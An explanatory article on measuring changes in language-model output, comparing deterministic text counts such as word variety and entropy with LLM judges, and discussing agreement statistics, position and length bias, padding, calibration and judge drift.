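# Measuring changes in generated text without an LLM judge: what deterministic text features can and cannot detect

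## Counting features and asking a model: two ways to measure a change in text

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Researchers retrain these models, shrink them to run on cheaper hardware, reword the instructions that precede every conversation, or damage particular parts to find out what they do. Afterwards, they want to know whether the model writes differently, and if so, how.

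Researchers can assess a dozen outputs by reading them, but experiments usually produce far more. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of five small models and looked for symptoms like those of aphasia (the impairment of language by brain damage). They had 112,426 outputs to score. No team of readers can read that many texts with steady attention, so researchers either use a fixed rule to compute numbers from each text or have a second language model read each text and answer questions about it.

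### One output, measured twice

In this invented example, the prompt (the text a user gives the model) asks for the steps to make a simple meal. Before the alteration, the model writes, "Boil the rice for ten minutes. Drain it, add salt and serve." Afterwards, it writes, "Boil the rice. Boil the rice. Boil the rice. Add salt and serve." To count words, we ignore capitals and punctuation and split the text at the spaces.

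| Count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 13 |
| Distinct words | 12 | 7 |
| Distinct words divided by all words | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Sentences identical to an earlier sentence | 0 | 2 |

Length hardly moved, while variety fell by almost half.

An LLM can also rate the same two outputs. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) presents a text-only test for language models that borrows its symptoms from clinical work on aphasia. It defines the symptom "perseverations" as "Repeating a word or phrase inappropriately", and an LLM returns 1 if the symptom is present and 0 if it is absent. Most readers would give the altered recipe a 1 and the original a 0, so the two methods agree here.

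The counting rule and the rater agree for different reasons. The rule counts sentences identical to an earlier one, so it returns 2 for a song that has the same line three times, just as it does for the rice recipe. Because the rubric says "inappropriately", a rater has to decide whether the repetition suits the task. Another line of the rubric, "meaning unclear", covers a message that is "vague or incomprehensible", and no obvious count corresponds to it. That line arguably doesn't apply to the altered recipe, since a cook could still follow it.

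### The basic terms

A *surface feature* is a number computed by a fixed rule from the characters and words of a text, sometimes together with its prompt. Each row of the table above is one. Surface features are *scorer-free*, because no person or language model rates the text, and *deterministic*, because the same input always gives the same value. A deterministic feature may still not measure anything useful.

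An *LLM judge* is a language model instructed to rate, label or compare texts. Its instructions often include a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with definitions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for a rubric's criteria. They must be stated in words, organised, independent of one another, and checkable by different evaluators with the same result. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, and an analytic rubric gives a score for each of several dimensions. An atomic rubric, such as the TAB's symptom list, gives a yes or no on each of many small propositions.

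Where a study wants a single score from many yes-or-no answers, it can add them up with weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the usual form:

s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is the judge's answer on one criterion, 1 or 0, and each w is the importance of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1. The addition is as mechanical as counting words. All the interpretation is in the v's, which depend on the wording of the criteria as well as on the judge. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats one judge with two different rubrics as two different evaluators. If a researcher rewrites a rubric halfway through a comparison, the scores before and after the change come from different evaluators.

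A *condition* is one setting of the experiment, such as one model with one kind of damage. The *baseline* is the unaltered condition, with which the researcher compares the others. A *lesion*, a term from neurology, means setting some of a model's weights to zero. Weights are the stored numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A condition's *feature profile* is the list of each feature's average over all the condition's outputs, which one can treat as a point in space.

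### Reliability and validity

If a bathroom scale always shows 5 kg too much, someone who weighs 70 kg will see 75 kg every time they step on it. The scale is *reliable* because repeated measurements agree, but it is not *valid* as a measure of body weight because it shows the wrong weight.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, define test–retest reliability as a judge's agreement with itself when it evaluates the same items again. Inter-rater reliability is the agreement between different raters. A deterministic feature automatically has test–retest reliability, and it also has inter-rater reliability if everyone runs the same code.

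The faulty scale can still measure *change* correctly, as long as its error is constant. If the person loses 3 kg, the display drops from 75 to 72, and the difference is right because the error cancels in the subtraction. With text, the error often may not be constant. If a judge gives higher scores to long answers, and a lesion shortens the model's output, the judge's error is larger in one condition than in the other, and part of the measured change comes from the judge's bias.

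An instrument can give highly repeatable readings and still measure the wrong quantity. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, a psychology paper on recognition tests, gives the example of using a measuring tape to find out the colour of a table. A word count can be misused in the same way. It is about as valid as a measure of length can be, but it may contain no information about whether the text makes sense. Validity therefore depends on what a number is used to measure, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have to re-examine it whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

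An LLM judge can also be reliable without being valid. Norman and colleagues describe the extreme case of a judge that compares two answers and always prefers the one in the first position. Its test–retest reliability is perfect because it returns the same verdicts on every rerun, but those verdicts have nothing to do with the answers. Adding more judges does not necessarily help. Roy and colleagues write that "Agreement is not validity", since several judges can share the same misreading of a rubric.

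### Cohen's kappa, and why rare symptoms lower it

Anyone who relies on raters, human or machine, needs a figure for how well they agree. The obvious one is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters them. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, point out that two coins, flipped together, "agree" about half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that one would expect from chance:

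κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. The numerator is the agreement in excess of chance, and the denominator is the largest possible value of that excess. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative number.

Suppose raters A and B each check 100 outputs for one rare symptom.

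| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: present** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **A: absent** | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two raters give the same label to 1 + 89 = 90 of the 100 outputs, so pₒ is 0.90. Each rater marks the symptom as present in 6% of outputs. By chance, both would mark it present with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 and absent with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, so pₑ is 0.8872. Kappa is then 0.0128 / 0.1128, or about 0.11, which is low despite the 90% agreement.

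The low kappa is fair here because nearly all the agreement comes from outputs in which neither rater marked the symptom. A rater who wrote "absent" for all 100 outputs without reading them would agree with A on 94, more often than B does, but would get a kappa of 0. If the symptom were common, with both raters marking it in 45 outputs, neither marking it in another 45, and the two still disagreeing on ten, raw agreement would still be 90%, but pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

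Kowalska and colleagues show the same effect in real data. Two examiners judged whether each of 60 dogs was fit for breeding, based on its left eye. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but they both said "no" to only one, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the agreed "yes" and "no" verdicts by hand, keeping the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

Some statisticians think that kappa overcorrects for chance agreement. Two experts who label almost everything "absent" because almost everything is absent deserve credit for being right. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* notes that kappa cannot reflect this. The formula also assumes that raters guess at random, which people don't do. A partial remedy is to report agreement on each label separately. For "present", this is twice the number of outputs that both raters marked,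 divided by the total number of marks they made. In the table above, that is 2 / 12, or 17%. The same calculation for "absent" gives 95%. The low kappa therefore reflects real disagreement between A and B about which outputs show the symptom, not just the symptom's rarity. If both raters had marked the same six outputs, kappa would be 1, but when a symptom is rare, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. If neither rater ever marks a symptom, pₑ is 1, the denominator is zero, and kappa is undefined. This matters for a rubric that lists many symptoms, since some may never appear in a given sample.

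### Three questions about a change

"Has the model's writing changed?" runs together three questions, and a method that answers one of them may be no use for another.

Detecting a change in text means testing whether the outputs of two conditions differ by more than two batches from the same condition would. Almost any repeatable measurement can be used, even one that is of no interest in itself. For example, if the share of commas shifts by more than chance allows, something has changed. The absence of a shift is weaker evidence that the text stayed the same, because the change may be in a property that nobody counted.

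Answering *How did it change?* requires features that describe the text and have names that match what their rules compute. In the rice recipe example, "identical sentences rose from 0 to 2" is a description, while "the model perseverates" is an interpretation because it implies that the repetition is inappropriate.

Meaning loss occurs when an output no longer has the content the task called for, or is incoherent, whatever its form. Swapping two words in the original recipe gives "Boil the salt for ten minutes. Drain it, add rice and serve." Every count in the first table stays the same, but the instructions no longer make sense. A good editor could also cut the recipe to half its length, changing most of the counts, without losing anything the cook needs.

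Counting can help answer the third question if someone justifies the link between the counts and the concept being measured. Wallach and colleagues separate an abstract concept from its *indicators*, which are observable things with a stated connection to the concept. In their running example, text that demeans social groups, a researcher might count particular linguistic patterns, such as comparisons of a group to an animal, and add up the counts. Someone first has to argue that these patterns make up the concept, then check that the resulting numbers behave as the concept should. People annotate the patterns in that example, since recognising such a comparison also takes interpretation. A count of distinct words would need a similar argument before it could serve as an indicator of a concept.

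### Why measure without a judge

One advantage of measuring text without a judge is lower cost. A script can count features in a hundred thousand texts on an ordinary laptop, while a judge needs at least one model call per text and another round of calls whenever the rubric changes. This argument has limits, because judges are themselves a way to save money on human readers. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) uses exact string matching where the prompt restricts the model to a fixed set of replies, and LLM coders, checked by a person, where the model answers freely. The choice between them depends on how much interpretation the behaviour needs.

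Exact repeatability is a stronger reason, I would say the strongest if the comparison has to last for years.

 

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) lists problems with using a language model to measure text: its output changes with the formatting of the prompt, its behaviour drifts as the provider updates it, and repeated calls can differ even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove random choice. A counting script will return the same figure for the same text years later if its rule is written down in full, including whether "don't" is one word or two. Counting does not remove randomness in the model under study, which may write different text on each request, so researchers still have to collect many outputs per condition.

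The last reason to count features is that counts avoid the known biases of LLM judges, such as favoring answers in a certain position or text like their own. Counts have blind spots too, but anyone can inspect the counting rule and work out what it misses. The tradeoff is that counts don't directly measure what the text means.

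## How a language model scores text against a rubric, and how reliable the scores are

Scoring text with an LLM judge takes five steps. The researcher writes a prompt that contains the rubric and perhaps an example answer. A script inserts the text, the judge generates a reply, the script extracts the verdict, and the researcher averages the verdicts for each condition. Each step can introduce different errors, and averaging removes only some of them.

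*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt. Under this prompt, the judge must write feedback based strictly on the rubric, then a fixed marker, then a whole number from 1 to 5. The prompt then gives an optional reference answer that deserves a 5, the criterion, a description of each of the five scores, the instruction given to the evaluated model, and that model's response. It ends with "Feedback:", and the judge continues from there.

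### The rubric in the prompt

Li and colleagues changed details of this prompt that should not affect the scores. They kept the responses and criteria the same, but listed the five score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or labelled the scores with letters or Roman numerals instead of digits. Five judges scored about 5,400 responses from four collections. The table shows results for a large and a small judge on the biggest collection, which also has human scores. "Changed" is the share of responses whose score differed from the one under the original prompt. The correlation compares the judge's ranking of the responses with the human ranking (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation).

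| Prompt | GPT-4o: changed | GPT-4o: correlation | Qwen3-8B: changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.57 | – | 0.51 |
| Scores listed from 5 to 1 | 24% | 0.58 | 46% | 0.52 |
| Scores in random order | 23% | 0.59 | 35% | 0.48 |
| Letters for digits | 18% | 0.56 | 31% | 0.48 |
| Roman numerals for digits | 17% | 0.58 | 33% | 0.48 |

Reversing the list changed almost a quarter of GPT-4o's scores, but the new scores matched the human ranking as well as the old ones had. Most of the changes were small, and the scores that changed moved by about 1.2 points on average. Some of the changes may be unrelated to the rubric, since Li and colleagues don't report a second run of the original prompt, which would have shown how many scores change when the prompt stays the same.

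Whether this matters depends on the size of the effect under study. Across all responses, reversing the list moved GPT-4o's scores up or down by an average of 0.29 points. The mean score can't have shifted by more than that, and it probably shifted by less, because rises and falls partly cancel. Still, if a lesion lowers the mean by 0.2 points, reordering the rubric might produce a change just as large. Using the same prompt for every condition avoids the problem, but it doesn't show which version of the prompt gives the right scores.

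Examples in the prompt have stronger effects. Li and colleagues began their study after they added one 4-point sample response to a prompt for grading a financial assistant and saw the scores of unrelated responses shift. In their experiments, a reference answer labelled with a score from 1 to 4 pulled several judges towards that score. A reference answer labelled 5 changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores, more than any reordering did, but it also brought the scores closer to the human ones. The share of changed scores therefore measures a judge's sensitivity to the prompt, not its error.

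### How much the verdict depends on the text

A more basic worry is that the judge's verdict may depend too little on the text it evaluates. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Four models answered the patients, and a seven-billion-parameter judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the wording of the criterion alone.

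The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on "met" and "not met", so guessing gives 0.50 even when one verdict is much more common than the other. Criteria that the judge marked "not met" tended to be longer and contained words such as "fail" and "not" more often.

This result could occur even if the judge made no mistakes, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. A classifier can learn, for example, that a criterion requiring an exact drug dose is usually marked "not met". The classifier's plain accuracy was also low for answers from one model, Gemma. It was right 83% of the time, while always guessing the more common verdict would have been right about 89% of the time.

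Bagaria and colleagues ran two further experiments whose results are harder to explain by difficulty. In the first, another small model wrote two answers to the same patient, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both right in only 38% of 493 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44%, and got both wrong in 18%. Flipping a coin for each answer would give 25%, 50% and 25%. In the second experiment, they kept the answer the same and replaced the criterion with its opposite. The verdict reversed in only 17% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32% for a Llama model's. In most of the other cases, the judge returned "not met" both times.

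Those results are poor, but the judge was weak. A small model also wrote the test answers and the reversed criteria, and some of them may not have come out as intended, even though the researchers inspected them. I wouldn't assume that a leading model fails as often. The test is easy to copy. Before using a judge, one can give it pairs of texts that should receive opposite verdicts and count how many pairs do.

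A model that scores text on several criteria may not evaluate each one separately. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) studied 25 small models as they graded 75 responses from an English exam. They made versions of good responses that were worse in only one respect, such as grammar, and recorded how the models' internal activity differed between the two versions. Adding the grammar difference to a model's activity while it graded a response with bad grammar raised the score, but adding the difference for another criterion, such as vocabulary, raised it almost as much. The matching criterion's advantage was only about 2% of the effect.

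Six scores from such a model may all reflect one general impression. Human raters have a similar weakness, known as the halo effect. The models in this study were not trained to follow instructions, so the result may not apply to the judges that researchers normally use. Still, it is a reason to check whether the verdicts on different symptoms in a list like the TAB's always rise and fall together.

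### Position bias

The next step is to insert the text. If the judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. Norman and colleagues measured this *position bias* in 21 judges from nine providers, as part of a study with 118 runs and about 541,000 judgments. They used MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with human preferences), JudgeBench (350 items with objectively correct answers) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer).

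To measure position bias, they showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders. Each answer comes first once, so a judge that ignores order should choose the first position half the time. Position bias is the distance between one half and the share of the time the judge chooses the first position. Leaving ties aside, a bias of 0.192 means that the judge chooses one position about 69% of the time. The table also shows Cohen's kappa between the judge and the reference labels.

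| Judge | Position bias | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Stronger models generally had less bias, with exceptions. DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) had twice the bias of GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), although its kappa was higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no bias (0.002), while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the largest values in the study. Researchers therefore have to measure the bias of the specific model they use.

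The usual remedy for order bias is to run each comparison in both orders, keep the verdict if the two runs agree, and record a tie if they don't. This prevents the bias from favouring either side, but it doubles the number of runs and leaves no verdict on the tied pairs, which are often the difficult ones. Norman and colleagues measured how often the order changed the verdict for 16 of their judges. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench items, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 38% of JudgeBench items. Older studies that they cite found rates of 25% to 50%.

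A judge with low average position bias can still be very inconsistent. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) made texts worse in controlled ways and had a small judge model choose between the original and the damaged version, showing each pair in both orders. In Swahili, the win rates in the two orders differed by only 0.08, but the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for just 48% of the pairs. Its errors favoured the first position on some items and the second on others, so they nearly cancelled in the average. KC used only ten source texts per language, so the exact figures are uncertain.

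Position bias doesn't arise when the judge scores one text at a time, as in the TAB. The scores may still depend on properties of the text that the rubric doesn't mention, of which length is the best known.

### Length and padding

Studies from 2023 and 2024 often found that judges preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found hardly any sign of this in 2026. The correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But they used only one comparison prompt, and they warn against assuming that the problem has disappeared elsewhere. A correlation across ordinary answers is also hard to interpret, because a longer answer may win by being more complete.

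Padding an answer with empty text changes its length but not its content. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, padded 545 student responses to a test of personal and professional skills. A typical question is how two friends who disagree about a schedule could have planned a group project better. The scoring system gave the original responses an average score of 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5.

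Restating the scenario at the end of each response made the text 77% longer but left the average score at 3.12. Adding a sentence that named the skill under test also had no effect (3.09), and pasting in a second copy of the whole response lowered the average to 2.82. Only a stock phrase about approaching the situation respectfully and without judgment raised it, to 3.28, and that phrase has some content relevant to the test. Earlier automated scorers were easier to manipulate. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study in which the same duplication moved an older type of system's scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

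These results are encouraging, but they come from one system with an unusual design, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. The system uses language models from the GPT-5 series only to identify features of each response, such as behaviour that shows collaboration. A regression trained on human ratings then turns the features into a score. Padding that adds none of these features can't raise the score much, but a judge that gives an overall score directly lacks this protection. KC's small judge, which gave direct verdicts, preferred a text padded with repeated sentences over the original in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones.

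Walsh and Ivan also corrupted the spelling. When they randomly changed 30% of the characters, leaving the text barely legible, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. It fell to 1.69 when they paired responses with a question that tested a different skill. Ignoring spelling is appropriate when scoring teamwork, but it could be a drawback when looking for damage to a model, because the judge would miss a lesion that mainly affects spelling.

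When a judge does favour length, a researcher can try to remove the effect statistically. The best-known method is from 2024, when Yann Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form:

log-odds of winning = a + b × L + c × d

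Here a is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and L is the difference in length between the two answers, scaled so that extreme differences level off. The last term accounts for each instruction's difficulty d, which may suit one model better than the other. After estimating a, b and c from the verdicts, one sets L to zero and recalculates the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

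Suppose a is 0.2, b is 1.2, the difficulty term is zero, and the model's answers are longer, with a typical L of 0.5. The log-odds are then 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.8, which gives a win rate of 69%. If L were zero, the log-odds would be 0.2 and the win rate 55%, so length accounts for 14 percentage points of the win rate.

The regression can't distinguish answers that won because they were longer from answers that won because they contained more. If a lesion makes a model stop halfway through its explanations, the answers become both shorter and worse, and correcting for length would remove part of the damage from the score along with the bias. The method is better suited to comparing two undamaged models than to studying an intervention that changes answer length.

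### Self-preference

Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that LLM evaluators recognise and prefer their own output. The obvious precaution is to use a judge unrelated to the models under study. Li and colleagues took this precaution only partly. Their judges were different models from the ones that wrote the responses, but one judge, GPT-4o, came from the same company as GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had written some of them.

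In a lesion study, if the judge is the undamaged version of the same model, the baseline's outputs will look most like the judge's own, and any self-preference will make the lesion appear more harmful than it is. A judge from another model family avoids this problem, but it may still give higher scores to fluent, conventional text, since most current models write in a similar style.

### Repeated runs

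A judge may give a different verdict when it scores the same text a second time. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature zero, but as few as 70% at temperature one, where the model chooses its words more randomly. Some verdicts change even at temperature zero because servers process many requests together. This can cause tiny rounding differences, which can change the word the model chooses when two are almost equally likely.

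To see how often this happens, Norman and colleagues had 16 of the judges evaluate the same items three to five times at temperature zero, making sure the provider generated a new reply each time instead of returning a stored one. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa that works for more than two sets of ratings. Alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on the harder JudgeBench, so most judges were highly but not perfectly repeatable.

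Two of the most repeatable judges also had the two strongest position biases. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992, the highest in the study, and a position bias of 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. A researcher who checked only reproducibility would have ranked Qwen 3 8B first of the 16 judges, although its kappa on JudgeBench was the third lowest of all 21. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend checking for position bias whenever alpha exceeds 0.95.

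Many researchers run the judge several times and take the majority verdict, which removes some of the random variation but not a bias that is the same in every run. Using several different judges can help with that bias if they make different errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% if they all make the same errors. Judges with similar training probably fall somewhere in between.

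### Extracting and averaging the verdicts

The script now has to find the verdict in the judge's reply, but replies sometimes lack a verdict or put it in the wrong format. Models that reason at length before answering can reach the output limit before giving a verdict. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in seven judges partly to avoid this, so their results may not apply to the same models with reasoning turned on.

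Missing verdicts are harmless if they are rare and equally common in all conditions. But damaged models may produce long or garbled text that the judge more often fails to score. If the script drops those cases, the average excludes the worst outputs, and if it counts them as "symptom absent", the model appears less damaged than it is. The number of missing verdicts for each condition is therefore worth reporting.

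Averaging greatly reduces random error. If individual scores are off by about one point in either direction, the average of 1,000 of them is typically off by only 0.03 points. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the texts in a condition share.

Average scores are also less sensitive to changes in quality when a judge uses only part of the scale. In Li and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the responses before they changed the prompt. With so many responses already at the top score, improvements can raise the average only slightly. A decline in an excellent answer may not affect the average either, if the answer still earns a 5.

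### Agreement with people

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its scores with human ratings, and the level of agreement depends heavily on the task. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five models from 2024 applied human-written rubrics to four kinds of text. Their scores' correlation with human scores was about 0.8 to 0.9 for dialogue and for answers to instructions, around 0.5 for summaries of news articles, and below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. The models were good at assessing clarity and fluency, but much worse when a rating required checking facts.

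Reported agreement also depends on the measure used. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same answer as the human raters 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap. Norman and colleagues, who attribute such gaps to it, put it at about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.77. The 85% also excludes every item that people called a tie. The kappa probably includes those items, and if so, disagreements about ties account for much of the remaining gap.

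A judge's good result on one collection is also weak evidence that it will do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. This is partly because the judges' MT-Bench results were so close that small differences changed the order. MT-Bench also measures something different, whether a judge shares people's preferences, while JudgeBench measures whether it can recognise a correct answer. For a study of symptoms in damaged text, neither collection replaces human ratings of that kind of text.

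### Simple prompts and elaborate ones

Many researchers have tried to improve judges with more complicated procedures. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared five procedures. A *single rubric* puts everything in one prompt. *Metaprompting* first has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail. *List of items* checks each required element in a separate call and adds up the results. *Criteria decomposition* splits a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria. *Prompt optimisation* uses a program called DSPy to search for better wording.

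Experts had already scored all the texts: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA. The table shows the average distance between the expert score and GPT-4.1's score, as a percentage of the scale. Lower is better, and a dash means the researchers didn't use the method on that task.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
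|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best everywhere, while the other methods sometimes did about as well and sometimes failed badly. Weaker judges did better when they took one item at a time. On the biology answers, this reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. The RAND summary reports that the single rubric improved results by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that comparison is with older or smaller judges using the same kind of prompt, not with the four other methods.

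Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1, using the single rubric, with people who had no expertise in the subject. GPT-4.1 was about 3 percentage points closer to the experts on essays, and neither was clearly closer on biology. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. Only three people graded each task, so the comparison is weak evidence about human graders in general, but it suggests that inexperienced readers aren't automatically a better standard than an LLM judge.

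### Calibration on human labels

*Calibration* means adjusting a judge's scores to match a sample of human ones. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps, using 200 human-scored texts per task. It measures agreement between the judge and humans with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On student essays, GPT-4o-mini with a plain rubric prompt reached 0.46. Calibration raised this to 0.54, and calibrating with 100 labelled essays worked as well as with 200.

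More labels stop helping because this kind of calibration can only replace each score with another. It can correct for a judge that is too strict by turning its 3s into 4s, but it can't separate a good essay from a mediocre one if the judge gave both a 3.

Hong and colleagues improved agreement further by collecting more information before calibrating. Their system, RULERS, converts the rubric into a checklist once and uses it for every text. The judge has to support its answers with evidence from the text, and a program checks that evidence where possible. A regression then combines the answers into a score on the human scale. Agreement on the essays rose to 0.71. The gain on summaries was much smaller, 0.40 against 0.37 for the calibrated plain prompt, a difference within the margin of error.

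This seems to contradict the RAND result that splitting up a rubric doesn't help. A likely reason is that Dev and colleagues set the weights of their sub-criteria using artificial examples written by a language model, while Hong and colleagues used real texts with human scores. Dev and colleagues suspect that their more complex methods fit the artificial examples too closely. A detailed rubric may need human labels before the detail helps.

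Calibration applies only to the kind of text in the labelled sample, which is its main limit for research on changed models. Hong and colleagues note that a very different distribution of scores may require new labels, and a severe lesion would produce such a distribution. The labelled sample should therefore include outputs from both the damaged models and the baseline.

### When the judge model changes

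Everything so far assumes that the judge stays the same, but a provider may update a model without changing its name. Norman and colleagues collected all their data within five weeks in March and April 2026, and they describe their results as a snapshot for this reason. They did not retest the judges later to check for drift.

Differences between named versions suggest what an update could do. On JudgeBench, kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, it was 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 for the same models. So an update might go unnoticed on one kind of text and change many verdicts on another. Even an improvement causes trouble if it comes partway through a study, because later conditions are then scored by a better judge than earlier ones.

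One solution is to use a judge with public weights, which researchers can keep and run themselves. One such model, GPT-oss 120B, reached a kappa of 0.69 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 had its reasoning switched off and might otherwise have done better. Running a model this large requires expensive hardware, and researchers also have to keep the software around it the same.

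Researchers who use a commercial judge can save every output and rescore them all whenever the judge model changes. They can also have the judge score a fixed set of texts at regular intervals. If those scores move by more than they do between two runs on the same day, the judge has changed. The fixed set reveals a change only if it contains the kinds of text the change affects, so it should include damaged outputs too.

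## Features counted from the output alone

A counting rule doesn't drift as a commercial judge can, and most of its weaknesses appear in texts short enough to count by hand. The table uses two invented texts and part of one real output. The *grass text* reads "The boy pushes the girl and she falls on the grass", and the *doubled text* reads "The boy pushes the girl. The boy pushes the girl." The *collapsed text*, "the. the. the. the. the. the. the. the.", comes from a small model after Roll and colleagues removed one of its components.

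| Feature | Grass text | Doubled text | Collapsed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Distinct words | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Unique-word ratio | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Repeated-token mass | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Distinct word pairs divided by all word pairs | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Letters divided by all characters except spaces | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Entropy, in bits | 3.03 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Entropy divided by its maximum | 0.95 | 0.96 | undefined |

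A word pair here is any two neighbouring words, even if a full stop separates them. In most rows, the three texts rank in the order a reader would put them. The last row is an exception, which the discussion of entropy below explains.

### Decisions that come before counting

The table treats "The" and "the" as the same word. A case-sensitive script counts five distinct words in the doubled text instead of four. The unique-word ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and the repeated-token mass drops from 0.40 to zero, because neither "The" nor "the" occurs more than three times.

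Researchers also have to decide what counts as a word. *Scoring Without the Engine* (Bajemon and Rochet, 2026) describes a script for rating web pages that keeps only unaccented letters, drops words of one or two letters, and removes about 180 common English and French function words. Under those rules, the doubled text becomes "boy pushes girl boy pushes girl", and nothing remains of the collapsed text. The rules may suit web pages, but in a lesion study they would erase some of the outputs researchers most need to detect.

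Other scripts count tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or garbled word may be several, so word counts and token counts differ most on damaged text. Either unit can work if the researcher reports it and uses it for every condition.

### Length and tiny responses

Length is the number of words or tokens in an output, averaged over the condition. It changes with almost everything, including the task, the instructions and where the model stops. It also tends to correlate with properties that people care about more. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 between a prompt's word count and GPT-4o's rating of how complex its task was. A change in length is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't show what caused it.

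Average output length can stay the same even when a model fails in two opposite ways. Suppose an intact model's answers run to about 40 words. A lesion makes half of them stop after two words and the other half repeat a phrase until they reach the output limit at 78 words, so the average is still 40. The *tiny-response rate*, the share of outputs shorter than a chosen cut-off, would reveal the first failure, and the share of outputs that reach the limit would reveal the second. An output limit also caps the measured length. Roll and colleagues stopped every output at 80 tokens, so a loop that would have run for thousands of tokens has the same length as one that was about to end.

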